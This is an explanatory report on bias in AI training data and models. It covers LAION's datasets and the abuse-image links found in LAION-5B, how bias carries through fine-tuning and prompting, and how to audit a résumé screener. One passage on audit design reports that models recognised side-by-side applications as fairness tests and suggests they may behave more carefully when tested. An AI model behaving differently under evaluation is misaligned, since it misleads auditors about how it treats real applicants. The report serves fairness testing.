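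The effect of the larger dataset varied with the size of the model. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, repeated the test with smaller models and found the opposite trend. In one of them, the share of Black men labelled "criminal" fell from 99.5 to 79.6 percent as the dataset grew. In the large model, the label became more common for every group of men, rising from 8 to 61 percent for white men. The share of Black men labelled "criminal" rose by 63 percentage points, while the share labelled "suspicious person" fell by 65, so the large model had already given most of them a derogatory label when trained on less data.

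The test also makes a model pick one of eight captions, seven of them offensive, which few products would do. The researchers warn that other labels or another sentence could reverse the results. Some separate evidence suggests that dataset size matters. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* (Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained on larger datasets came closer to people's biased first impressions of faces. But a vendor can't predict how a model will treat people from the size of its dataset or the amount of hate in it, and has to test the model.

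One test is not enough to check a dataset. *DataComp* (2023), which compares ways of filtering a public collection of web images, found that its models labelled faces as non-human at most 0.1 percent of the time. But those trained on filtered data misclassified 20.7 percent of the Black men in one set of photographs as women.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

In December 2023, Thiel reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included links to child sexual abuse material (CSAM). Thiel, then at the Stanford Internet Observatory, told Tech Policy Press in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* that the work began after an outsider noticed suspicious material and couldn't get anyone to act. Thiel's team submitted the dataset's web addresses to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that recognises known abuse images. According to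 404 Media, this check found 3,226 suspected instances, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them.

The finding also showed that some image generators had trained on a dataset that linked to real images of child sexual abuse. Fortune (2023) reported that anti-abuse researchers had previously thought such models produced abusive images by combining what they had learned from adult pornography and ordinary photographs of children.

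LAION withdrew LAION-5B and LAION-400M on 19 December. The datasets contain only links, but developers use them to download the pictures. Thiel warned that anyone who had downloaded the pictures, even in late 2023, probably possessed thousands of illegal images (quoted in the AI Incident Database).

Eight months later, LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, a cleaned version with 5.5 billion pairs, after comparing the dataset with lists from two child-protection organisations and from Thiel. These lists contain hashes, short codes that a program computes from a file or web address. LAION could find matches without opening any images because it had already computed hashes for its own images in early 2023, for a different security purpose. The comparison used more than 16 million hashes and matched 2,236 links. LAION removed all of these, as well as links to private photographs of children that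 Human Rights Watch had reported.

LAION calls 2,236 links a strict upper bound and thinks many of them were already dead. The bound is reasonable for material the organisations knew about in July 2024, but the comparison could not find abuse images that nobody had catalogued. Resizing a picture also changes its hash completely, so the comparison misses an altered copy unless that copy's hash is listed too. LAION had run its own filters before the first release, and concluded that filters alone can't guarantee the removal of abuse images from web-scale data.

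### Why withdrawn data stays in use

LAION urged everyone with an old copy to switch to the new version or delete whatever the new version left out. It couldn't make them do so, and deleting entries from a dataset doesn't change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended that distributors stop offering such models where feasible. PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024) notes that the company Runway removed the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face.

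Peng and colleagues measured how long withdrawn data can remain in circulation by examining 946 papers that cited three face and person datasets or their offshoots. In April 2019, Microsoft withdrew one of the datasets, MS-Celeb-1M, and researchers at Duke University withdrew another, DukeMTMC. Critics had objected to how the makers collected the images and how others used them.

| What remained after withdrawal | MS-Celeb-1M | DukeMTMC |
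|---|---|---|
| The original dataset | On two public archives | None found |
| Derived datasets with the original images | 5 | 2 |
| Code repositories with models trained on the data | 20 | None found |
| Uses in sampled papers from 2020 | 54 | 73 |

The sample covered about a fifth of the relevant papers, so the true number of uses was probably several times higher. It also left out companies that use data without publishing anything. An earlier count by the same researchers, *Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*, found at least 135 papers that used DukeMTMC after its withdrawal. Of these, 116 used derived datasets, according to a summary in *The importance of tracking dataset retractions and updates* (2020).

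Many researchers may not have known anything was wrong. Microsoft told a journalist that it had removed MS-Celeb-1M because "the research challenge is over", and one of DukeMTMC's creators apologised, but not on the dataset's own channels. Taking down the websites also removed the official copies of the licences, so people who still had the data could no longer easily look up its terms. Peng and colleagues recommend that dataset makers announce a withdrawal explicitly and try to show the notice wherever copies remain.

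Licence terms get lost whether or not a dataset is withdrawn. Microsoft allowed only non-commercial research with MS-Celeb-1M, but of 21 repositories offering models trained on it, 3 kept that restriction and 18 used licences that permit commercial use. The researchers also found nine repositories offering models trained on ImageNet under commercial licences, although ImageNet is also a non-commercial dataset. They call their evidence on licences preliminary, but it fits what Jewitt and colleagues later found for models and applications.

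Some of these relabelled models may not break the rules. A representative of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building models, relayed legal advice that a model's weights may be far enough removed from the data for commercial use, but said there was no official answer. Dataset makers can reduce the doubt by stating whether their terms cover trained models. A vendor should trace a dataset to its original publisher and read the terms there, because the label on a copy may be wrong.

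### Turning a datasheet into a check

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheet for an electronic component. The document answers questions under seven headings: motivation, composition, collection, preprocessing and labelling, uses, distribution, and maintenance. The researchers worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers. Product teams that tried an early version tended to avoid a separate section on law and ethics, so the researchers spread those questions among the other sections.

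A small vendor doesn't need the whole list. The staffing-software firm only prompts its base model and can't see the pre-training text, but it can apply the questions to a public set of résumés it might use for testing. The forum can apply them to the labelled comments it trains on.

| Question | Test résumés for the screener | Labelled comments for the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the text? | Real applicants, or somebody inventing them? For which jobs and countries? | Users of which site, and in which years? |
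| Who labelled it? | Recruiters making real decisions, or paid raters? | How many people per comment, and did they know the slang and dialects? |
| For what purpose? | To match skills to jobs, or to predict past hiring? | To study insults, or to decide what to remove? |
| Under what licence? | Does it allow commercial testing, and did the applicants agree? | Does it allow commercial use of a model trained on the data? |
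| Who is missing? | People with career gaps, foreign degrees or disabilities? | Groups that appear only as targets of abuse? |

The last question can rule out a dataset that passes all the others. If the word "Muslim" appears almost only in abusive comments, a filter can learn to treat the word itself as a sign of abuse, even if every label is correct. The forum can add harmless comments by and about Muslims from its own archive, and keep some of them for the test set. The staffing firm can write extra résumés for the people its test set lacks, but it won't have recruiters' decisions on those résumés to compare with the scores.

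A datasheet is limited by what the dataset's makers know, and they often don't know the age, race or dialect of the people in their data. Gebru and colleagues say that a datasheet doesn't prove what a dataset contains, and that makers can't foresee every use. *A Critical Field Guide for Working with Machine Learning Datasets* (2025) advises users to look for problems beyond those the makers list, because new ones may have appeared since the list was written or may arise from the new use. A one-minute web search for the dataset's name and the word "withdrawn" may show whether it has been withdrawn.

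Even a frank datasheet may have little effect on how people use a dataset. *LAION-5B*, the paper that introduced the dataset, states in its datasheet that nobody should use the data for decisions about people, and that "under no circumstance" should anyone put a model into production using the data as is. LAION nevertheless released its links and captions under CC-BY-4.0, a licence that permits commercial use. Stability AI, one of the dataset's two sponsors, helped develop Stable Diffusion, which became a commercial product. *DataComp* likewise rejects any use of its data, or of models trained on it, for decisions involving people. A vendor of hiring software who finds such a warning should choose a different dataset or model.

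### Whether to publish such data at all

Thiel thought LAION should not have released its dataset as it did. In remarks quoted by PetaPixel, Thiel argued that an internet-wide scrape belonged in a research operation, if anywhere, and needed far more rigorous attention before release. The open release gave anyone access to links to abuse images and gave companies free material for products that the datasheet advised against.

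Birhane and colleagues harshly criticize LAION's methods but defend publishing the data, because outsiders can audit only what they can access. Their own results support this argument. OpenAI's CLIP labelled even fewer faces "human being" than the model trained on LAION-400M did, and nobody outside OpenAI can search CLIP's training data for the reason. If LAION had kept its data private, the models trained on it might have behaved just as badly, and Thiel could not have checked the links.

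Even so, LAION-5B was public for about 21 months before Thiel's report, and the outsider who first noticed the problem could not get it addressed. Auditing also takes substantial resources. Birhane and colleagues put the storage needed for LAION-2B-en at 6.2 terabytes, and their sample covered about 0.6 percent of its captions. A publisher could do some of this work before release, starting by checking the dataset against the child-protection organisations' lists.

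The auditors' argument justifies giving access to auditors, but not necessarily to everybody. LAION now asks people who want Re-LAION-5B to state their affiliation and agree to use it for research. That could exclude useful critics, since two of the people who audited the captions were independent researchers. LAION's newer datasets will be even harder to check. One, listed in LAION's *News & releases*, contains 13 million hours of video, which would take one person nearly 1,500 years to watch nonstop.

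## Adapting a base model, and whether its biases carry over

A vendor adapting a base model has to decide where to address unfairness, usually with little time or money. It can choose a base model with milder stereotypes or try to remove them before adapting it. Or it can improve the labelled examples and instructions for the task and the tests of the finished product. The better choice depends on how much of the base model's bias survives adaptation.

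*Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need* (Steed, Panda and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "bias transfer hypothesis" for the idea that a base model's biases survive fine-tuning. The strong form holds that stereotypes a model picks up in pre-training persist through fine-tuning and cause harm in the finished product. The weaker form allows for other causes but holds that the base model mostly determines the harm. If the hypothesis is right, a publisher who repairs one model protects people affected by every product built on it. Otherwise, a vendor may still sell an unfair product even after picking a base model with a good bias score.

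Testing the hypothesis requires measuring both intrinsic and extrinsic bias. Intrinsic bias is a skewed association in the base model, such as a tendency to follow "nurse" with "she". Extrinsic bias is a difference in how the adapted model treats groups in its task, such as a lower selection rate for women. A publisher can measure intrinsic bias before release, but measuring extrinsic bias requires the product and suitable test data. According to *A word association network methodology for evaluating implicit biases in LLMs* (2025), intrinsic tests alone are not enough to predict how bias will appear in a model's output.

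### What fine-tuning did to RoBERTa's biases

Steed and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa for two tasks. RoBERTa is an open-weight model with 125 million parameters that fills in missing words instead of predicting the next one. In the first task, BIOS, the model had to identify a person's occupation, out of 28, from a short online biography. The dataset contains more than 400,000 biographies, and the researchers used a version without pronouns. In the second, WIKI, the model had to judge whether comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages were toxic, using a dataset of just under 130,000 comments, each labelled by a person.

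To measure intrinsic bias for the first task, they used short sentences such as "she is a nurse" and calculated

pronoun ranking bias = log(*p*<sub>she</sub> ÷ *π*<sub>she</sub>) − log(*p*<sub>he</sub> ÷ *π*<sub>he</sub>),

where *p* is the probability the model gives the sentence with that pronoun, and *π* is the probability with the occupation blanked out. Dividing by *π* corrects for any general preference for one pronoun. Suppose "she" has a probability of 0.6 in the nurse sentence and 0.3 with the occupation blanked out, while "he" has 0.3 and 0.6. The score is then log 2 − log 0.5, or about 1.39, which means that the model associates nurses with "she". A score of zero would be neutral.

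The measure of extrinsic bias was the true positive rate for she/her biographies divided by the rate for he/him biographies. If a classifier recognises 60 of 100 surgeons who use she/her and 78 of 100 who use he/him, the ratio is 0.77. A recruiter who used this classifier to search for surgeons would miss a larger share of the women than of the men.

The researchers used the same approach for comments. They had RoBERTa complete phrases about people from 50 identity groups, such as gay or Muslim people, and scored how negative the 20 most likely words were. After fine-tuning the model, they compared its false positive rate on comments that mention each group with its overall rate.

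They then altered the base model before fine-tuning and checked whether the finished classifier changed. In some runs they added random noise to the grid of numbers that represents words. In others they skipped pre-training and started from random weights. For the biographies they also used SentDebias, a method that finds the directions in which the numbers for gendered words differ and subtracts that part from each word:

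*ĥ* = *h* − *γ* Σ ⟨*h*, *v*<sub>j</sub>⟩ *v*<sub>j</sub>.

Here *h* is the list of numbers for a word, the *v*<sub>j</sub> are the gender directions, and *γ* sets how much to subtract. The standard setting is 1, and the researchers tried values up to 50.

SentDebias lowered the pronoun ranking bias as intended. But at every setting, surgeons' biographies with he/him pronouns were still 1.3 times more likely to be classified correctly than those with she/her. Without pre-training, the gaps for the 28 occupations were about as large as the pre-trained model's and had a correlation of 0.93 with them, although accuracy fell from 86.3 to 80.4 percent. A model can evidently learn these gaps from the biographies alone.

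The comment task gave the hypothesis a little more support. Adding noise or skipping pre-training reduced the median bias modestly, but the largest biases, such as the one against the word "gay", did not shrink and sometimes grew. Skipping pre-training also cut the filter's accuracy from 94.3 to 67.4 percent, so few forums would have used that version.

The biases of the unaltered base model did partly match those of the finished classifiers. The correlation was 0.43 across occupations and 0.59 across identity terms. Steed and colleagues suspected that the fine-tuning data explained the match, because biographies on the web and RoBERTa's pre-training text come from the same culture. To separate the two influences, they estimated

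log(true positive ratio) = *β*<sub>0</sub> + *β*<sub>1</sub> × (pronoun ranking bias) + *β*<sub>2</sub> × (share of she/her biographies),

with further terms for the test sentence and the version of the model. In the unaltered model, the pronoun ranking bias explained about 3 percent of the variation in the true positive ratio, and adding the share of she/her biographies raised this to 50 percent. Across all the pre-trained versions, an occupation with ten percentage points more she/her biographies had a ratio about 6.5 percent higher. Reducing the base model's bias by 0.3, roughly what SentDebias achieved for nurses, went with a rise of only 0.5 percent.

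The base model had more influence on the comment filter. The filter's false positive rate rose by 3.7 percent when the base model's negativity towards a group rose by one standard deviation, and by 6.3 percent when the share of toxic mentions of the group's identity term rose by ten percentage points.

### Why balancing the biographies did not help

Although the share of she/her biographies matters a lot, a vendor may not close the gap by making the shares equal. When Steed and colleagues balanced the pronouns in each occupation by dropping biographies with the more common one, the gaps hardly changed, and their correlation with the original gaps was 0.94.

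The regression compared existing occupations, and those with few women differ in more than the number of women. People may also write differently about the women in them. Suppose biographies of male surgeons tend to list operations and prizes, while those of female surgeons more often mention teaching and children's clinics. A classifier that learned to recognise surgeons from operations and prizes will miss some of the women. Dropping half of the men's biographies changes the proportion of women but not the wording of the remaining biographies. The pronouns had already been removed, so the classifier must have relied on other words.

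Baksi, Singh and Joshi (2024), in *Downstream bias mitigation is all you need*, tested this explanation with BERT, an older model much like RoBERTa. Balancing the biographies failed again. They then searched for words that BERT represents much as it represents "he" and "she", checked by hand that these words were related to gender, and deleted the top 75 from the data. This shrank the gap for every occupation, and when they also skipped pre-training, the gap almost disappeared. A vendor could try the same with résumés, but should check the words before deleting them, since a word that hints at gender may also describe relevant experience, such as work in a maternity ward.

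In the comment task, Steed and colleagues deleted every comment that mentioned an identity term and fine-tuned the pre-trained model on the rest, but the pattern of bias stayed much the same, with a correlation of 0.93. The model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, probably because it had learned the association from web text that uses the word as an insult. The pattern disappeared only when the researchers deleted all the mentions and also skipped pre-training. Without pre-training, a small number of mentions in the data was enough to bring it back.

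The bias against "gay" therefore had two sources, the base model and the fine-tuning data, and either could produce it alone. This makes the results on the base model harder to interpret. If a vendor cleans the base model and sees no improvement, the model may still have been a source of the bias, because the fine-tuning data can produce the same bias. Cleaning only the data can fail for the same reason.

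### When a repair to the base model carries over

An earlier attempt at repair had gone better. Jin, Barbieri and colleagues (2020), in *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on one dataset while penalising it for relying on words such as "Muslim". They measured this reliance by deleting the word and seeing how far the prediction moved. The training minimised

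task error + *α* Σ *φ*(*w*, *x*)²,

where *φ*(*w*, *x*) is the movement when word *w* is deleted from text *x*, and *α* sets the weight of the penalty. They then replaced the model's final layer and fine-tuned it on a second dataset with no further measures against bias. A publisher could carry out the first stage once, and each vendor would need only the second.

In one experiment, the first dataset came from Gab, a social network, and the second from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. The researchers tested the resulting hate-speech filters on 25,000 harmless sentences from the *New York Times* that mention identity groups. The F1 score in the table combines the share of hateful posts a filter catches with the share of its flags that are correct. Higher scores are better.

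| Training of the Stormfront filter | F1 score | Harmless sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Stormfront only | 53.7 | 26.9% |
| Gab first, no penalty | 55.8 | 23.0% |
| Gab first, with the penalty | 56.4 | 18.8% |
| Stormfront only, with the penalty | 51.5 | 16.3% |

The early repair carried over, although about half of the improvement over the first row came from the extra training on Gab. Applying the penalty on Stormfront itself reduced wrong flags the most but lowered F1 somewhat. These figures are averages over runs that varied widely, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points for wrong flags in the first row. A larger test on 77,000 artificial sentences ranked the four methods the same way.

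The approach did not always work. In a task of matching pronouns to people, training on biographies first widened the gender gap, and the repair undid only part of the increase. Repairing several biases at once worked with one combination of datasets but mostly failed with another. The early repair did help with posts in African American English, where a direct repair had failed. Jin and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't work as well as a direct repair but is easier for vendors, who may lack the data or skill for a direct one.

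The repair by Jin and colleagues may have lasted because it changed more of the model. They retrained the whole model on a task close to the final one, whereas SentDebias adjusts the numbers that represent words by a fixed formula. They also found that their repaired model put little weight on identity words and that further training tended not to change this. Steed and colleagues see no conflict with their own results, which also suggest that fine-tuning can overwrite some of what a model learned in pre-training.

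More recent work also supports repairing the base model. In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) asked versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and Phi-3 questions such as "Who often has difficulty paying back their loan?" and compared the probabilities of the answers "women" and "men". Their training method lowers the probability of the stereotyped answer, raises that of the other answer, and penalises any remaining difference between them, because the model might otherwise swap one bias for the opposite one. The method also keeps the model close to the original on neutral text.

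They then used the repaired models to make predictions from three standard datasets on credit, employment and income. Gender gaps narrowed in most settings without a significant loss of accuracy, and narrowed further when the researchers added repairs at the task level. They chose the final version of each model for its accuracy alone, so the narrower gaps did not come from picking the fairest version. But the study covers only differences between men and women, and its data are tables of facts about people, which are simpler than résumés.

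A publisher can also act against bias during pre-training. In *Fairness Dynamics During Training*, Patel, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025) followed the open-weight Pythia models as they learned to associate occupations with genders. Bias sometimes appeared suddenly and did not always change in step with the usual measures of performance. Stopping one model's training early could have improved its score on the researchers' measure of fairness by 92.5 percent, while reducing its accuracy on a standard test of word prediction by 1.7 percent. Outsiders could work this out because Pythia's publisher released copies saved throughout training, whereas most publishers release only the final weights.

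### What fine-tuning leaves in place

In Steed's experiments the fine-tuning data were biased themselves. A vendor with cleaner data faces a different problem, because the data may not contain the examples needed to correct the base model. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *When does Bias Transfer in Transfer Learning?*, explain why with a very simple classifier that multiplies each feature of an input *x* by a weight and adds up the results. For each training example, the adjustment to the weights is proportional to

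(*σ*(*w*ᵀ*x*) − *y*) *x*,

where *σ*(*w*ᵀ*x*) is the predicted probability and *y* is the correct label. The adjustment is always a multiple of *x*. If a feature is zero in every example, its weight never changes. A screener of this kind that had learned to mark down women's colleges would continue to do so if no résumé in the new data mentioned one. Language models are less tidy, because training on one word also changes weights that affect others.

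The researchers tested the idea on image classifiers. They added a small yellow square to some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, trained a model on the altered dataset, and fine-tuned it on other datasets that had no squares. The fine-tuned model was more likely to misclassify a test photograph when a square was added to it. The effect was stronger when they retrained only the last layer than when they retrained all the layers. They also added squares at random to images of every class in the fine-tuning data, so that a square did not predict the class. This removed the bias when they retrained all the layers, but not when they retrained only the last.

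Biases about people were harder to remove. Salman and colleagues trained a model to tell old faces from young ones, using 4,000 old men, 1,000 young men, 1,000 old women and 4,000 young women. The model learned to associate men with old age. They then fine-tuned it on equal numbers of old and young women, and it was still more likely to call a man old. The bias also remained when they used equal numbers of men and women in both age groups, even when they retrained every layer.

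The researchers had deliberately made the first set of photographs unbalanced, so the experiment shows that such a bias can survive fine-tuning, but not how often it does. They also found biases that nobody had planted. ImageNet models associate a round yellow shape with tennis balls, and such a shape still skewed the model's answers after fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, which contains no tennis balls. Models trained only on CIFAR-10 did not have this problem.

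In *From Global to Local*, however, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) found no consistent link in a more recent type of system. They connected each of ten CLIP models, which had similar accuracy but different levels of bias, to the language model Phi-3 to build systems that caption pictures and answer questions about them. They froze CLIP and Phi-3 and trained only a small connector between them. None of the 28 correlations between bias in CLIP and bias in the finished systems was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (*p* = 0.06). With only ten models, a correlation has to reach about 0.65 to be significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate link.

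Ramos and colleagues suggest that the language model evens out the differences. Each connector learns to translate CLIP's output into a form the same Phi-3 model can use, and the results end up nearly alike. The average similarity between the models rose from 0.940 to 0.994, where 1 means identical. The finished systems may therefore share any biases that come from the language model or the training data, and replacing CLIP would not remove them.

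The study's results are also a reason to distrust a single score for intrinsic bias. The CLIP model with the fourth-lowest gender bias on a whole set of photographs had the highest on photographs with guitars. A vendor's own material may differ just as much from the set that a publisher tested.

### Prompted models keep the pattern

Most of this research involved further training, but the staffing-software firm in the earlier example only prompts its model. In *Bias after Prompting*, Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues (2025) studied prompted Llama 3, Falcon and Mistral models. Their main test was WinoBias, a set of 3,160 sentences. Each sentence contains a pronoun and two occupations, one stereotypically male and one stereotypically female. In half of the sentences, the grammar determines whom the pronoun refers to, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse and asked her about the appointment".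 In the other half, the pronoun could refer to either person, as in "The carpenter phoned the nurse because she was running late".

For each occupation, the researchers compared how often the model chose it in sentences with male and female pronouns. If a model picks carpenter in 70 percent of sentences with "he" and 40 percent with "she", the gap is 30 points. They measured these gaps first without instructions, using the probabilities the model gave to each occupation, and then with the question written as a multiple-choice prompt. Across 40 occupations, the correlation between the two sets of gaps was at least 0.94 for every model. On a separate question-answering test, the correlation was at least 0.98 for age, 0.69 for religion and 0.42 for nationality.

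A high correlation means the pattern of bias persists, but it doesn't show how large the bias is. Suppose the gaps are 40 points for carpenters, 20 for cooks and −30 for nurses before prompting, and 4, 2 and −3 afterwards. The correlation is 1, even though prompting has removed nine-tenths of the bias. The averages below use the absolute value of each gap, so biases towards men and women don't cancel out.

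| Average gap between pronouns, in percentage points | No instructions | Instructions | Instructions and three examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 22.0 | 9.9 | 11.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36.9 | 27.8 | 25.7 |
| Falcon 40B | 29.5 | 28.2 | 27.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 34.1 | 27.8 | 29.2 |

Prompting cut the average bias of Llama 3 70B from about 22 to 10 percent but hardly changed Falcon's. The figures for Mistral with instructions may be wrong, because the paper gives identical results for it and Llama 3 8B on every measure, which looks like a copying error.

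Prompting also leaves the weights unchanged, so both measurements come from the same model tested on the same sentences. This makes a high correlation less surprising than it would be after fine-tuning. Sivakumar and colleagues argue that some earlier studies found weak links partly because they used different measures before and after adaptation, so they use the same measure for both. They make no claim about causes, and the closest they come to testing one is a small experiment in which adjusting the parts of the network whose activity differed most partially reduced the bias. Their recommendation that publishers build fairer base models is reasonable, but correlation alone cannot show how much this would help.

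They also tested whether a vendor could remove the bias by rewording the prompt. Asking Llama 3 8B to explain or reconsider its answers made the average gap slightly worse. A more elaborate method, which first replaces the sensitive words with neutral ones, cut the gap from about 28 points to 6. But with Mistral and Falcon the same method left the correlation at 0.93 or higher, so a vendor that finds a helpful wording has to retest it after changing models. Telling Llama 3 8B that most people in stereotypically male jobs are women, and that most people in stereotypically female jobs are men, reduced the gap to 9 points, but such a false statement might create new errors in a real screener.

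### From an association to a decision

Choosing between a carpenter and a nurse is quite different from deciding whom to interview. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared associations and decisions directly, using Chilean surnames that suggest an elite or an ordinary background. It tested eight models, including the open-weight DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Maverick. In the association task, each model divided 100 points among possible universities or types of school for a person with a given surname. In the decision task, it scored invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, with only the name changed between versions.

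Most of the models associated the elite surnames with high status. The difference from common surnames was 62 points for Gemini 3.6 Flash, yet that model scored applicants with the two kinds of name almost identically. In five of the eight models, a formal test showed that the effect on scores was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, which the study treated as practically zero. The results for the other three were imprecise or borderline, and none consistently favoured the elite names. Across all eight models, the correlation between the strength of the association and its effect on scores was 0.20 (*p* = 0.63), but this sample is too small to rule out a real link.

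The two studies' results may differ because the models had different amounts of relevant evidence. In an ambiguous WinoBias sentence, a model has only the stereotype to guide its choice, while each of Abdullah X's applicants came with four kinds of relevant evidence. The WinoBias results fit this explanation: with instructions, Llama 3 70B's average gap was 17.1 points on ambiguous sentences and 2.7 on those where the grammar gives the answer. If this explanation is right, stereotypes would matter most for applicants whose résumés contain little relevant information. But Abdullah X tested only signs of social class, and some earlier audits found that names suggesting race or gender changed hiring recommendations.

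### Choosing where to work

The evidence supports a different starting point for each method of adaptation.

| Method | Where to start | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Compare several base models on the real task, with the real prompt | Good for a persistent pattern of bias, mixed for its effect on decisions |
| Retraining the last layers | Choose another base model, or retrain more layers | Mostly from image classifiers, with the CLIP study as an exception |
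| Fine-tuning all layers | Check the labels and wording of the task data | Good for two tasks with small, older models |
| Low-rank adaptation | Test for bias from both sources | Little direct evidence |

For a prompted product, the choice of base model matters because the vendor has no training data to correct. In the WinoBias test with instructions, the average gap was nearly three times as large for Falcon 40B as for Llama 3 70B. The vendor should compare models using its own prompt and realistic applications, since Abdullah X's results suggest that a published stereotype score may not predict hiring decisions. Comparing three models on 1,000 test résumés would cost little, though writing or finding the résumés would take time.

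A vendor that retrains only the last layers can do less to correct what the earlier layers learned, and Salman's results suggest that balancing the new data may not be enough. Retraining every layer does not reliably preserve or remove a bias either. In Jin's experiments, freezing most of a repaired model sometimes lost the benefit of the repair, perhaps because a model with less freedom to adapt relies on simple cues such as identity words.

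With full fine-tuning, it makes sense to start with the task data by finding words that stand in for gender or another trait, correcting bad labels, and adding harmless examples about groups that the data mention only in insults. Equalising the number of examples per group is easy but had little effect in the BIOS experiments. A repaired version of the base model is also worth trying if the publisher offers one, and Arzaghi's results suggest that repairing both the model and the task data can help more than repairing either alone.

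Low-rank adaptation freezes the original weights but can still change the output of many layers, so it falls somewhere between the two kinds of fine-tuning that Salman and Jin compared. A vendor using it can fine-tune two different base models on the same data and compare the gaps in error rates between groups. If the gaps differ, changing the base model may help. If they are the same, the task data are the likelier source, although two models trained on similar web text may have learned the same stereotype.

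## Testing a résumé screener

Now that the staffing-software firm in the earlier example has chosen a base model and written its prompt, it can run a paired audit before it sells the screener. It submits pairs of applications that differ only in a sign of group membership, usually the name, and compares the screener's answers. If one group's candidates consistently do better, that sign must be the cause.

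Economists first used this method on human employers. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) describes two American experiments. In the first, published in 2004, Bertrand and Mullainathan answered job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with fictitious résumés, and those with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. In the second, Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a gap of 1.6 percentage points. Gao and colleagues ran the same kind of test on 14 language models, seven of them open-weight, and published enough of their counts for readers to repeat the calculations.

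### Fixing the version and building the pairs

The firm should first record the model file, prompt, cut-off score and settings it is testing. One important setting is the temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At a temperature of 0, the model picks the most probable token. The test should use the same settings as the product. Many firms compress a downloaded model by rounding its weights. This can change borderline answers, so these firms need to test the compressed copy.

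Gao and colleagues took 6,006 advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States and invented four applicants for each. Every applicant appeared once with a distinctively Black name and once with a distinctively White one, which made 24,024 pairs. Education, work history, age and gender stayed the same within a pair. The researchers prompted the model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the applicant a phone interview.

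The models received one application at a time, which makes the test harder to recognise. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) also gave five recent models four identical applications side by side under different names. The models ranked all four equally every time. When asked what the requests were for, the models described 89 percent of the side-by-side requests, and none of the single-application requests, as tests of fairness or bias. A model that recognises a test may be more careful than it would be with real applicants.

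The pairs are easy to build badly. In two of their side experiments, Vohra and Ravikiran varied the wording of the instructions, and one version seemed to lower the scores of applicants with Black names by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. But their schedule had happened to put Black names on weaker applications. When they compared the same applications under different names, the gap disappeared. The staffing firm can avoid this mistake by giving every résumé every name. It should also use several names for each group, because a single name can suggest age or social class as well as race.

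### Counting the disagreements

OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo, a closed model from 2023, gave the following answers. The two disagreement counts are exact figures from the paper, and the other two counts are estimates based on its reported callback rate of 91 percent.

| | Black-named candidate: yes | Black-named candidate: no |
|---|---|---|
| **White-named candidate: yes** | about 21,200 | 953 |
| **White-named candidate: no** | 443 | about 1,500 |

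Pairs in which both candidates got the same answer do not affect the gap. If *b* is the number of pairs in which only the White-named candidate got a yes, *c* the number in which only the Black-named candidate did, and *n* the number of pairs, then

gap = (*b* − *c*) ÷ *n* = (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024 = 2.12 percentage points.

If names made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. In 1,396 tosses, heads should come up about 698 times, and 953 would be astonishing. McNemar's test expresses this as a single number:

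*χ*² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² ÷ (*b* + *c*) = 509² ÷ 1,396 ≈ 186.

The 1 is a small correction for counting in whole pairs. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only 5 percent of the time, so 186 leaves almost no doubt that GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White names in this test.

McNemar's test treats the pairs as independent, but each advertisement supplied four of them, so an unusual advertisement could count four times. To allow for this, Gao and colleagues drew 2,000 new samples of whole advertisements from their data and recalculated the gap in each. The middle 95 percent of the results ran from 1.82 to 2.43 points. Testing many models also risks false positives, because about one unbiased model in 20 will fail at the 5 percent level by chance. With 14 models, a standard correction lowers the threshold from 0.05 to 0.0036. Two small race gaps, for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast, were no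 longer significant after this correction.

A small vendor may not want to run 24,024 pairs. For an 80 percent chance of detecting a gap at the 5 percent level, it needs roughly

*n* ≈ 7.85 × *d* ÷ *g*²,

where *d* is the share of pairs that disagree and *g* is the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo's figures (*d* = 0.058 and *g* = 0.0212), about 1,000 pairs are enough. A gap of half a point would require about 18,000. A firm that tests 200 pairs can expect to find only gaps of about five points or more, so a clean result from such a small test is weak evidence of fairness.

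None of the 13 later models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names before the correction for multiple tests, by up to 3.01 points. The results for gender were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while most of the later models favoured women. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models and suggest that post-training caused it. That is plausible, but they included only one model from 2023 and did not test the cause.

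### What a small gap can hide

Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, had the largest race gap. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 pairs, or about 15 percent. Only the Black-named candidate got a yes in 2,183 of these pairs, and only the White-named candidate did in the other 1,460. Most of these differences cancel out, which leaves a net gap of 3 points in favor of Black-named candidates.

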